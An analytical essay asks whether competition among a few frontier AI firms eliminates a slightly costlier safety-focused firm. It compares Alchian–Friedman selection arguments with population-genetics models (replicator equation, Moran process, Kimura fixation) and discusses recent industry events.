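# Does market selection eliminate a slightly costlier AI firm when only a few compete?

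## The argument that competition removes careful AI firms

Frontier AI firms, most clearly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the highest current capability. Each must decide how much to spend on safety, which includes testing models before release, research on making them behave as people intend, and delays when a test goes badly. Part of that spending pays for itself, because customers want products that work reliably. The rest protects people who are neither customers nor shareholders. In this argument, a "careful firm" is one that pays for this additional protection while its rivals do not, and so has higher costs than they do. The term is not a judgment about any actual company.

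Many writers on AI risk think competition will eliminate careful firms. If they are right, voluntary safety spending does little except help the firms that spend least on safety take over the market. But it is uncertain how much a small extra cost hurts a firm's chances of survival when only three to six firms compete and much of what happens to them depends on luck.

### The steps of the argument

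The argument begins from the claim that safety puts a firm at a disadvantage, which writers on AI call an alignment tax or safety tax. The EA Forum defines this tax as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. The disadvantage need not be financial. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo 2020) separates performance, cost and date. A safer system may do its tasks less well, cost more to build or run, or arrive later than a rival's. To compare firms, it helps to convert all three into a cost gap, the careful firm's extra cost as a share of its revenue.

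The blog post *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) points out that training language models on human feedback restricts what they write, and that this restriction is a large part of what made them worth paying for. Some safety work therefore earns more than it costs. But careless firms have the same reason to do that work, so it creates no cost difference between them and a careful firm. The argument applies only to safety work beyond what customers will pay for.

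Next, rivals skip that remainder, which they can do because most of the harm it prevents would fall on outsiders. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) contains a standard statement of the consequence: developers who want to slow down give an advantage to less scrupulous ones, and firms with rigorous safety procedures are slower and may lose out.

The careful firm therefore grows more slowly. An EA Forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, describes two ways this could happen. Investors who doubt that safety spending is necessary may prefer labs that spend the money on computing power. Cautious labs may also turn down profitable contracts, and the post gives Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as an example. The cost gap then causes a growth gap, which is a difference in yearly growth. The two gaps may differ in size, since a firm with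 patient investors might absorb a cost for years without growing any more slowly.

The last step of the argument is that, in time, only careless firms remain. This depends heavily on how much time passes. Suppose a careful firm starts at the same size as a rival and grows two percentage points a year more slowly. After ten years it is still about 82% of the rival's size, and it takes roughly thirty-five years to fall to half, whereas ChatGPT came out only four years ago.

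*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the most developed evolutionary version of this last step. Following the biologist Richard Lewontin, Hendrycks says natural selection operates wherever members of a population vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. He expects that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. But his population consists mainly of AI systems, which could go through millions of generations in a human lifetime. A handful of companies is a very different population, so applying his conclusion to companies requires further argument.

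*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* challenges the same step on economic grounds. The claim that a firm cannot bear even a small tax assumes an efficient market, whereas the post expected AI to be developed by a few large, rather conservative companies with plenty of slack. The post was right about the small number of firms, but the race has not soon settled into a "cosy and slow oligopoly", as it predicted.

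### Selection and incentive

Competition can reduce safety in a market in two ways. The first is selection, in which careful firms shrink, stall or close while careless ones expand, even if no manager changes their mind about safety. Competition can also give managers an incentive to cut safety because they fear losing, in which case every firm may survive.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* conflates selection with incentive. It warns that rivals may outcompete rigorous firms, which is selection, and a few lines later that competitive pressure will push even companies that want to take care into neglecting safety, which is incentive. Its historical cases all illustrate incentive. Ford rushed the Pinto to market because of competition from imported cars, Boeing hurried an updated airliner to keep up with Airbus, and Union Carbide cut maintenance and training at its Bhopal plant as profits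 fell. These cases show firms neglecting safety under pressure, but none involves a careful competitor that went out of business.

Formal models of AI races are mostly about incentives too. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms that split their resources between speed and safety, in work described in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. They found that each firm puts a smaller share into safety as more firms enter. They also found that if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down as well, which is nearly the opposite of driving the careful firm out. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a game in which players choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it against each other. In any equilibrium where no player randomizes, all of them choose the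 same level of restriction, even if they weigh victory against catastrophe differently. Such a market would have no unusually careful firm for selection to remove.

The two processes are connected. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Allan Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued that once a rival adopts a useful technology, a group must either adopt it too or lose resources to the fitter group. Most groups foresee this loss and act before it happens, much as an aircraft designer uses a wind tunnel instead of crashing a series of planes. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection". His main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and the country began to modernise without first being conquered.

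Japan faced a real threat. An AI company that cuts its safety budget because it believes the market would otherwise destroy it is also relying on a claim, that competition eliminates firms with higher costs. That claim may be false when the extra cost is one or two per cent of revenue. Even if it is false, firms in these models would have the same incentive to race to be first.

### Three meanings of "eliminated"

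The plainest meaning is that the firm closes, through bankruptcy or because a buyer absorbs it.

A firm can also survive but fall behind the frontier. Microsoft and Amazon are both enormous, yet Pejic (2026) observes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that they work heavily with other companies' models instead of their own. Safety spending did not put them in that position. But if a careful firm ended up there, its shareholders might be content even though its safety practices no longer affected the most capable systems. For anyone worried about AI risk, that would be almost as bad as the firm closing.

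A firm may instead keep its place and drop the costly practice. Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks that it had published since September 2023. Under the earlier versions, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. The third version (Anthropic, 2026) replaced that trigger with more flexible responses. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy document's reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*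 (2026) had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

In one sense, competition did eliminate carefulness here. But Anthropic gave up the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do, and nine months later it carried out the largest stock market debut on record. It seems to have responded to an incentive, with market selection only something it predicted. A defender of the original argument could answer that Anthropic prospered because it dropped the pledge in time, and the sequence of events doesn't rule that out. A single pledge is also only part of what a company spends on safety.

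### Fitness, selection, drift and fixation

Population genetics has terms for the contest between a small disadvantage and luck, which we can explain with an urn. The urn holds five balls, one white and four black, and the white ball represents the careful firm. We draw a ball, note its colour, put it back, and place a new ball of that colour in a second urn. After five draws, the second urn holds the next generation, and we repeat the procedure from that urn.

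Now suppose the hand picks any given white ball 2% less often than any given black one. This is a difference in fitness, the rate at which a type reproduces or expands, and the steady change it causes in the mix is called selection. The mix would change even if the hand picked every ball equally often, because five draws seldom reproduce the urn's exact proportions. This random part of the change is called drift. Eventually one colour fills the urn and the other cannot return, which geneticists call fixation.

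With five balls, drift has a much larger effect than selection. White disappears in the first round 32.8% of the time with a fair draw and 33.4% of the time with the 2% handicap. Over many rounds, white fills the urn one time in five with a fair draw and only slightly less often with the handicap.

If the urn instead holds a thousand balls, 200 of them white, chance typically changes the number of white balls by a dozen or so in a single round, while the handicap removes about three. The handicap's effect is therefore too small to notice after one round, but it is in the same direction every round. After a hundred rounds, fewer than forty white balls remain on average, and white has almost no chance of ever filling the urn.

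Drift does not protect a careful firm. In the small urn, white still vanishes about four times in five because it starts with only one ball, and the descendants of any particular black ball run nearly the same risk. The failure of the only careful firm in a market of five is therefore very little evidence about whether carefulness was the cause.

### The market in December 2026

Six firms are arguably at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX (which has merged with xAI, the maker of Grok) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The number changes with the measure used. In October Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, found that Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places on its overall index, but that five firms, including Google, Meta and Moonshot, each led at least one of the nine tests behind it. First place also changes hands quickly.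 Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, had Google one point ahead in the first week of November, but Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had passed it by the 17th. Commentators who give more weight to money and market position disagree about which firms lead. Pejic sees a race between Anthropic and Google, which until recently also included OpenAI, while Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, names Anthropic and OpenAI. TMTPost's *四位掌权者，四种命运*, a Chinese survey from August, lists four American leaders, with xAI as the fourth. New entrants are rare because entry costs so much. Pejic calls access to capital a major moat, and Anthropic raised $107 billion from its stock market debut and an accompanying private placement. Parekh puts the computing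 commitments of Anthropic and OpenAI at $895 billion and $750 billion. 卜 reports in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌* that Meta, which is trying to catch up, planned to spend as much as $145 billion on AI infrastructure this year.

### Four views

Some argue that competition in a market like this will eventually eliminate a careful firm whose costs are even slightly higher, usually citing the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman. People who reason from population genetics reply that chance outweighs a small cost gap when there are few firms, as it does in the urn of five. Others doubt that markets reward the lowest cost. If they don't, a costlier firm may not grow more slowly. Still others deny that firms evolve in any useful sense, because a company can rewrite its own practices overnight and leaves no offspring. But firms copy one another, and copying can spread a practice or eliminate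 it without any firm closing.

Part of the disagreement is about what the balls in the urn represent. Frontier AI has a handful of firms but millions of customers and a great many dollars, so the urn is large if the balls represent customers or dollars. The rest of the disagreement depends more on evidence about how much of the difference in firms' growth comes from efficiency, whether firms fail because of high costs or bad luck, and how large a plausible safety cost is compared with the swings in revenue that frontier AI firms already have.

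## The view that even a small cost gap is decisive

People who think competition punishes every avoidable cost usually cite the economists Armen Alchian, Stephen Enke and Milton Friedman, who wrote between 1950 and 1953. Economists assumed that firms maximise profit, yet managers seldom know their costs and customers well enough to do so. All three argued that this ignorance might not matter, because firms that happen to do the wrong thing lose money and disappear.

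### Alchian, Enke and Friedman

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be travelling, because everyone on the other roads will have run out of fuel. The prediction holds even though none of the travellers planned anything.

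In Alchian's example, wages rise and every businessman says he will not change the size of his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs than the others. As higher-cost firms close, the average surviving firm uses less labour than before, even though no firm has changed. The argument against the careful firm is the same, with safety staff in place of labour, and it doesn't depend on any manager being afraid of losing.

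But Alchian's test for survival is fairly easy to pass. A firm only has to make a profit, and for that it must do better than its actual competitors, who may all be performing badly. A careful firm that spends $92 for every $100 of sales still earns $8 and stays in business, even if its rivals spend $90. Alchian also gave luck a large role. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the two players are even again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A company's long life is therefore poor evidence that it was well run.

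Enke, whom Alchian thanked for his criticism, made a stronger claim in 1951. In a passage that Blume and Easley (2007) quote in *Market Competition and Selection*, he argued that when firms actively compete, only those close to the best possible position will earn the "normal profits" they need to survive. These are just large enough to stop investors from moving their money elsewhere. Falling prices could have this effect. If the rivals in our example cut their price from $100 to $91, they still make a dollar on each sale, while the careful firm loses a dollar even though its costs haven't changed.

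Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that a business will prosper and expand if it behaves as a profit-maximiser would, even if its managers act out of habit or by chance, and that other businesses will tend to lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal issue, describes this as the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's version as much milder. Alchian claimed only that relatively better firms survive, whereas Friedman inferred that firms come close to maximising profit. Any unprofitable safety spending is therefore a handicap on Friedman's account, but only if rivals spend less on Alchian's.

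Later economists tried to prove the stronger claim. Luo (2009), in *Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition*, modelled an industry in which one firm enters each period, picks its output at random, never changes it, and leaves when its accumulated profits turn negative. Firms also differ in their technology and in the demand for their products. In the long run, the survivors are almost certain to be firms that combine the most efficient technology and the most favourable demand with the output that maximises profit. A firm that chose the right output but has higher unavoidable costs still disappears, which is close to what the argument predicts for a careful firm. However, Luo's proof assumes that firms are tiny relative to the market, entry is cheap, and a new competitor arrives every period. It does not cover frontier AI, which has a handful of enormous firms and few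 entrants.

### Hendrycks's version

Hendrycks makes the evolutionary argument by asking whether AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which he labels variation, retention and differential fitness. His argument does not rely on prices or profits.

Variation is likely because companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI. Some will also impose weaker constraints than others, for example by telling a system not to get caught breaking the law instead of not to break it. Retention is easy because even a developer who trains a model from scratch reuses the designs, data and training environments that worked before. Fitness differs because customers adopt some systems more than others and competitors imitate the successful ones. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, where users abandoned Internet Explorer and Microsoft built its successor,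 Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

He thinks this process has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers then moved to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to understand.

Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, agrees that competition between AI companies meets the three conditions. He and Simon Friederich still reject Hendrycks's conclusion, arguing that people guide the selection, as dog breeders do. A careful firm also seems to meet the conditions, since it spends more on safety than its rivals, keeps a similar budget from year to year, and grows more slowly because of the extra cost.

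The conditions hold however small the cost gap is, so they give the direction of change but not its speed. Hendrycks accepts that the strength of selection matters. In an appendix, he writes that anyone who thinks selection on AI systems will be weak has to argue for slow adaptation, few different agents, and little competition. This test gives a mixed result for frontier AI firms, since there are few of them but they compete hard.

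### How a small gap compounds

To find the speed, we can use the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker developed in 1978. Hummel and McAfee, in *Evolutionary Consumers*, describe it as the most widely used model of evolution in its literature. For market shares, it is:

ds/dt = s × (g − ḡ)

Here s is a firm's market share, g is its yearly logarithmic growth, and ḡ is the share-weighted average growth of all firms. A firm that grows more slowly than average loses share in proportion to the share it still has.

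Suppose there are five firms of equal size, and one of them is careful and grows more slowly than the others by 0.02 a year (the growth gap, δ). The average includes the careful firm, so that firm grows only 0.016 more slowly than the average. In the first year its market share therefore falls by 0.2 × 0.016, or about a third of a percentage point, which hardly anyone would notice.

But the loss recurs every year. If we compare the careful firm with one rival, the market average cancels out, and the ratio of their sizes after t years is the starting ratio times e^(−δt). The ratio halves every 0.693/δ years, or about every 35 years when δ is 0.02. At that rate, the careful firm's market share falls from 20% to 17% after ten years, 11% after thirty-five and 3% after a hundred. It never reaches zero, but a firm with 3% of the market could hardly stay at the frontier.

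The growth gap might also widen as the careful firm falls behind. Training a frontier model costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so the smaller firm has to spend a larger share of its revenue on it. Suppose that for every 10% by which the careful firm is smaller than its rival, it loses another percentage point of yearly growth. It would then be half the rival's size after about sixteen years. The size of this effect is a guess, but a defender of the view could reasonably say that assuming a constant growth gap understates the careful firm's disadvantage.

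### Thin margins magnify the gap

An extra cost of 2% of revenue can reduce growth by more than two percentage points. Suppose firms pay for growth only out of profit, and the careful firm's rivals have a 10% profit margin and grow by 30% a year. The extra cost takes a fifth of the careful firm's profit, so the firm can grow only four-fifths as fast, or 24% a year. The gap in log growth rates is ln 1.30 − ln 1.24, or about 0.047, so the careful firm's size relative to each rival halves in about 15 years.

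The careful firm's managers might not feel they were losing, because their company would grow more than twentyfold over those 15 years. Its rival would grow more than fortyfold.

The result depends heavily on the margin. In each row below, the rivals grow 30% a year and the careful firm's extra cost is 2% of revenue.

| Rivals' profit margin | Share of profit lost to the extra cost | Careful firm's yearly growth | Growth gap | Years until the size ratio halves |
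|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | one tenth | 27% | 0.023 | 30 |
| 10% | one fifth | 24% | 0.047 | 15 |
| 5% | two fifths | 18% | 0.097 | 7 |
| 2% | all of it | 0% | 0.262 | 2.6 |

Enke had something like the bottom row in mind, where competition has left firms with almost no profit. Fast growth also widens the gap. With a 10% margin and rivals that double in size every year, the careful firm grows by 80% a year, and its size relative to theirs halves in under seven years. If the rivals grow by only 3% a year, the halving takes more than a century. On this reasoning, a small extra cost does the most damage in a young, rapidly growing industry.

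Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter analysed growth out of retained profits in much more detail. According to Blume and Easley, Nelson and Winter found that profit-maximising firms grow fastest and eventually dominate if prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology. In Blume and Easley's own work, prices can change as firms grow. This can change which firms are most profitable, and inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones.

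Outside funding weakens the link between profit and growth. Friedman recognised this when he wrote that a business that fails to maximise returns "can be kept in existence only by the addition of resources from outside". He treated such funding as an exception, but it is common in frontier AI, as Anthropic's $107 billion fundraising shows. If investors pay for half of each firm's growth and ignore the difference in margins, the careful firm in our example grows by 27% a year instead of 24%, and the ratio takes 30 years to halve. If investors pay for all of it on equal terms, the firms grow at the same rate.

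Blume and Easley point out that if investors forecast correctly and can trade against every risk, they will give no capital to a firm that fails to maximise profit, so it will never produce anything. If some investors misjudge the firm's prospects, its survival depends on how long their own money lasts. The same is presumably true of investors who knowingly accept a lower return because they care about safety.

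### When the products are identical

A small cost gap can also be decisive much sooner, without any compounding. Suppose two firms sell an identical service for $100, customers can switch freely, and either firm could serve every customer. The careless firm, whose costs are $90, cuts its price to $91.90. The careful firm cannot match this without selling below its cost of $92, so nearly all its customers leave at once. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It requires only two firms, so having few competitors does not by itself protect a careful firm.

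The nearest case in AI is probably an open-weight model, which any cloud company can download and sell access to. If one host charges more than another for the same model at the same speed, customers have little reason to stay. But the leading firms' own models have different strengths, so a customer who needs the best model for a particular task is unlikely to leave over a 2% difference in price. And a firm whose data centres are full cannot take on its rival's customers, so it has little reason to cut its price.

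Frontier AI is therefore some distance from this extreme, but it could move closer. If the leading models became interchangeable and computing power became plentiful, a careful firm could lose most of its customers within months because of a cost gap that now seems trivial.

### What the view needs

The compounding argument works only if the growth gap persists. Alchian noted that if the petrol moved to a different road, some of the stranded travellers could set off again while others stopped. Conditions for AI firms could change too. If regulators required every firm to adopt the careful firm's safeguards after five years, the careful firm would stop falling further behind. With a growth gap of 0.02, it would be about 10% smaller than its rivals by then. A serious accident at a careless firm might even reverse the gap.

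For a small cost gap to be decisive, lower costs must also lead to faster growth. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and it isn't guaranteed even in theory. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power can sometimes outlast profit-maximising rivals by giving up some of its own profit in a way that reduces theirs by more.

Selection also takes time. For the ratio to halve within a decade, the growth gap must be about 0.07 a year, more than three times the 0.02 we started with. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models of competing organisations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison that took a very long time to settle. In many cases, stronger strategies never displaced a weaker one that had gained an early foothold. A careful firm that is already among the leaders may have such a foothold.

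Finally, the argument holds only if luck averages out. In the replicator equation, as used here, every firm grows at a steady rate, but real firms have good and bad years unrelated to safety. A single year in which the careful firm grew by 60% and its rival by 30% would make up for ten years of a 0.02 growth gap.

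## The view that chance outweighs a small gap when firms are few

Geneticists often study populations so small that two of them can start out identical and end with opposite results, which cannot happen in the replicator equation. People who apply the geneticists' models to firms reach a very different conclusion from Friedman's. They say that a 2% disadvantage among five firms hardly affects which type wins.

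### The Moran process

The usual model is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. It replaces one member at a time, whereas our earlier urn replaced all five balls in every round. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (Souza, Ferreira and Neves, 2018) describes a version in which each step begins with two random draws. We draw one member to die, with every member equally likely, and one to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness. A copy of the member that reproduces then replaces the one that died. If we draw the same member both times, nothing changes.

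To apply this to firms, suppose the frontier has room for N firms, and i of them are careful. When a firm fails or falls behind, a newcomer replaces it and copies how one of the current firms operates. (Whether companies really reproduce like this, and whether firms are the right unit to count, are separate questions.) The relative fitness r is a careful firm's chance of being copied divided by a careless firm's chance. N is fixed, so the process cannot represent a market that shrinks from five firms to three.

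If one of five firms is careful and has fitness r = 0.98, the five fitnesses add up to 4.98. The number of careful firms rises to two if the newcomer copies the careful firm (0.98/4.98) and replaces a careless one (4/5), which happens 15.7% of the time. The number falls to zero if the newcomer copies a careless firm (4/4.98) and replaces the careful one (1/5), which happens 16.1% of the time. The mix stays the same in the remaining 68.2% of cases. Without the disadvantage, a rise and a fall would each have a probability of 16%.

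### Deriving the fixation probability

In general, the number of careful firms goes up or down by one with these probabilities:

rise = [ir / (ir + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N]

fall = [(N − i) / (ir + N − i)] × [i / N]

If we divide the probability of a fall by the probability of a rise, everything cancels except 1/r, so a fall is 1/r times as likely as a rise, however many careful firms there are.

Let φ(i) be the chance that every firm ends up careful, if i of them are careful now. With no careful firms the chance is zero, and with N of them it is 1. In between, φ(i) must equal the average of the values it could take after the next step. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, rearrange that condition in a way that, for constant r, gives:

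φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (1/r) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

So each extra careful firm adds 1/r times as much to the chance of a takeover as the previous one did. Going from no careful firms to one adds φ(1), going from one to two adds φ(1)/r, going from two to three adds φ(1)/r², and so on. The N additions must sum to 1, because together they take us from no chance to certainty. Summing this geometric series gives the fixation probability:

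φ(i) = (1 − r^(−i)) / (1 − r^(−N))

If r is exactly 1, the fraction becomes 0/0. But the additions are then all the same size, so φ(i) is simply i/N.

### The odds for one careful firm in five

With r = 0.98 and five firms, the additions are in the proportions 1, 1.020, 1.041, 1.062 and 1.084. They sum to 5.208, so a single careful firm's type takes over with probability 1/5.208, or 19.2%, compared with 20% if it had no disadvantage.

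The careful type sometimes takes over even at a severe disadvantage. It does so 12.2% of the time at r = 0.8, and 3.2% of the time at r = 0.5, where a newcomer is half as likely to copy a given careful firm as a given careless one.

In Moran's process, firms lose their places purely by chance, but a costlier firm should arguably be more likely to lose its place. Altrock and Traulsen, in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, analyse a process in which less fit members both reproduce less and die sooner. If both effects are equally strong, a fall in the number of these members becomes 1/r² times as likely as a rise. Our careful firm's chance of taking over the market then drops from 19.2% to 18.4%, which is still close to 20%.

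A small disadvantage matters much more in a large population. In each row below, careful members start with a fifth of the places and r is 0.98. Without the disadvantage, their chance of taking over would be 20% in every row.

| Places | Careful at the start | Chance that the careful type takes over | Places × disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 19.2% | 0.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 12.8% | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 7.6% | 2 |
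| 200 | 40 | 2.2% | 4 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.03% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | about one in ten million | 20 |

The odds tilt against the careful type by the same 2% at every step. But with five places, a short run of luck can be enough, because the careful type only has to gain four more places than it loses. With a thousand places, it has to gain 800 more than it loses.

### When a population is small enough for luck

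The last column of the table contains the rule that geneticists use. It comes from a formula in Kimura (1962), *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*. Kimura treated a gene's share of the population as a continuous quantity whose change in each generation has a certain average, due to selection, and a certain variance, due to chance. For a gene with a constant advantage s, the chance of a takeover from a starting share p is:

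u(p) = (1 − e^(−4Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

A disadvantage makes s negative. Kimura's organisms carry two copies of each gene, and his population turns over completely in each generation. In the Moran process, each member counts once and drift is twice as strong per generation, so 4Ns becomes Ns. Geneticists account for such differences with the effective population size, which is the size of an idealised population (much like our urn) that would drift as much as the real one. Five firms in a Moran process have an effective population size of 2.5.

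With five firms, s = −0.02 and p = 0.2, the Moran version of the formula gives 19.2%, the same as the exact calculation. The match is surprisingly good, since Kimura assumed a large population. He also assumed small changes, and the approximation gets worse as the disadvantage grows. At r = 0.5 it gives 5.8%, while the exact figure is 3.2%.

When N times s is small, the formula for the Moran process reduces to roughly p + ½Ns × p(1 − p), which gives 0.2 − 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.192 for the careful firm. The number of firms and the disadvantage enter only as a product, so halving the number of firms protects a careful type from selection about as well as halving its disadvantage.

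In the 1970s the geneticist Tomoko Ohta proposed that many mutations are slightly harmful but "nearly neutral", meaning that the effective population size times the disadvantage is less than one. Selection removes these slightly harmful mutations from large populations, but in small ones they behave almost like mutations with no effect, and some spread to every member by chance.

Selection reliably prevails only when the number of firms times the disadvantage is well above one, and its effect grows gradually as that product rises. In the table, a product of one cuts the careful type's chance by about a third, and a product of four cuts it by almost nine-tenths. With five firms, the product reaches one only when the disadvantage is 20%, the r = 0.8 case above.

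Here, as often in genetics, selection is called weak when this product is small, meaning that selection is so slight for the size of the population that chance mostly decides the outcome. The phrase "weak selection" has another meaning in game theory. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004) use a number w for how much the result of a game contributes to a player's fitness, and call selection weak when w is much less than one. A w of 0.02 is small by that standard however many players there are. Yet as the table shows, a 2% difference in fitness hardly matters among five players and is overwhelming among a thousand.

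Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, show how the compounding argument and the genetic one can both be mathematically sound. They consider a single member with advantage s in a population of size N, and let s shrink towards zero while N grows without limit. The member's chance of taking over depends on which happens first. If s shrinks first, the chance is about 1/N + s/2, so a slight disadvantage (a negative s) lowers it only a little. If N grows first, any disadvantage reduces the chance to zero.

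The replicator equation describes very large populations. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, derive it from the Moran process by letting the population grow fast enough for selection to outweigh drift. Anyone who applies it to five firms is therefore assuming away drift, the random change that, on this view, outweighs a small cost gap.

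### A disadvantage that varies

The disadvantage so far has been a steady 2%, but it could also vary. Safety spending might lose a firm business in most years and win it business after an accident at a careless rival. Kimura also considered genes whose advantage varies at random from one generation to the next. This variation affects every carrier of a gene at once, so it does not average out in a large population. He showed that even a gene with an advantage on average could disappear from a very large population as a result.

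By the same reasoning, a type with an average disadvantage can win. Ohta found that a type behaves as if it were neutral when its average advantage is less than half the variance. An average disadvantage of 2% would meet that condition only if the yearly or generational swings had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 30 points, Kimura's formula would give a careful type that starts with a fifth of a very large population about a 5% chance of taking over, compared with one in ten million in the last row of the table. The safety budget itself seems unlikely to cause swings of that size, though a disaster that turned customers against careless firms could cause one.

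The disadvantage may also depend on what the other firms do. Nowak and colleagues studied players who meet repeatedly and can cooperate or cheat. Some always cheat, while others play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. A single tit-for-tat player can have a better chance of taking over than it would by luck alone, but this is harder in a very small population, where helping a competitor puts the helper at a significant disadvantage. With the payoffs in the paper's example, tit-for-tat has this advantage in a population of three only if encounters last more than 10.5 rounds on average, compared with three rounds in a very large population. The same formula gives a threshold of 5.5 rounds for a population of five. A careful firm that gives its safety research to four rivals faces a similar problem, because any benefit to them counts heavily against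 it.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an evolutionary model of an AI race by Domingos and Han in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round. Unsafe work is faster but makes the winner more likely to suffer a setback. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is always to be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compared human players' choices with a model that has four strategies, including these three. The model correctly predicted the direction of risk's effect on those choices, including the drop in unsafe choices at the highest risk. If careless firms bear enough of the risk themselves, r could rise above 1, making carefulness an advantage. But the argument about careful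 firms concerns safety work that mostly benefits outsiders, which is closer to the low-risk case.

### If firms sometimes switch

In the Moran process, a type that dies out never returns. Real firms sometimes change their practices for internal reasons, such as a new chief executive, so a careful firm could reappear in a market of careless firms. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) makes the field's standard assumption that such switches are rare among developers, users and regulators. Each new practice then dies out or spreads to everyone before the next switch, so the population is almost always uniform.

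In a market of five firms with r = 0.98, a lone careful firm takes over an otherwise careless market 19.2% of the time, and a lone careless firm takes over an otherwise careful one 20.8% of the time. Traulsen and Hauert show that the ratio of two such probabilities is the product of the step ratios, which here is r^(N−1) = 0.98⁴, or about 0.922. If switches in both directions are equally common, this is also the ratio of time spent all careful to time spent all careless, so the market is all careful about 48% of the time. A population of a thousand firms with the same disadvantage would be all careful for less than two-billionths of the time.

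Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, found that models of this kind have the same mathematics as certain physical systems. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* explains that a small population corresponds to a high temperature. Small populations spend much of their time with types that are not the fittest, just as hot particles spend much of their time in states that cold ones rarely occupy. It matters a lot in small populations which mutations are most common.

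So it matters which way firms tend to switch. Suppose a careless firm becomes careful half as often as a careful one becomes careless. The share of time that five firms are all careful then falls from 48% to 32%, whereas the 2% disadvantage lowered it only from 50% to 48%. Competitive pressure on managers could easily produce a bias like this. If it does, the incentive to cut safety makes firms in a small market careless far more often than selection does, even though no careful firm has to fail.

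The 48% is also an average over a very long time. If each of the five firms had a 1% chance of switching in any year, one of them would switch about every twenty years, and only about one in five of those switches would spread to every firm. The market would go from all careless to all careful, or back, roughly once a century. If firms switched much more often than that, a new switch would often happen before the last one had spread or died out, and the market would usually be mixed.

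### Chance does not protect the careful firm

A lone careful firm's type usually dies out, 80.8% of the time with the 2% disadvantage and 80% of the time without it. Its disappearance is therefore weak evidence of a disadvantage. Someone who starts out thinking it equally likely that carefulness carries a 2% disadvantage or none should raise the probability of a disadvantage only to 50.2% after seeing the type disappear. A takeover by the careful type would be only slightly more informative, lowering that probability from 50% to 49%.

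In a market this small, the number of careful firms at the start affects their chance of prevailing much more than a percentage point of extra cost does. Under the same formula, removing the cost disadvantage entirely raises the chance that careful firms take over from 19.2% to 20%. Starting with two careful firms instead of one raises it to 38.8%, even if both bear the full extra cost.

### How long it takes

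Fixation, in which one type takes over the whole population, requires many replacements. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, give the average for a type that starts with one member and has no advantage or disadvantage. When such a type does take over, it takes N(N − 1) steps on average, which is 20 for a population of five. The average falls to 10.4 if we also count the four in five cases where the type dies out, so those cases must take about eight steps on average. These counts include steps that change nothing because the newcomer copies the same type as the firm that left.

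If one place at the frontier changed hands every two years, a takeover by the careful type would take forty years on average. After five replacements, or ten years, a careful type with no disadvantage would have died out in 46% of cases and taken over in only 0.5%. Both types would remain in the rest. For someone interested in the next decade, the chance that at least one careful firm remains may matter more than which type eventually takes over.

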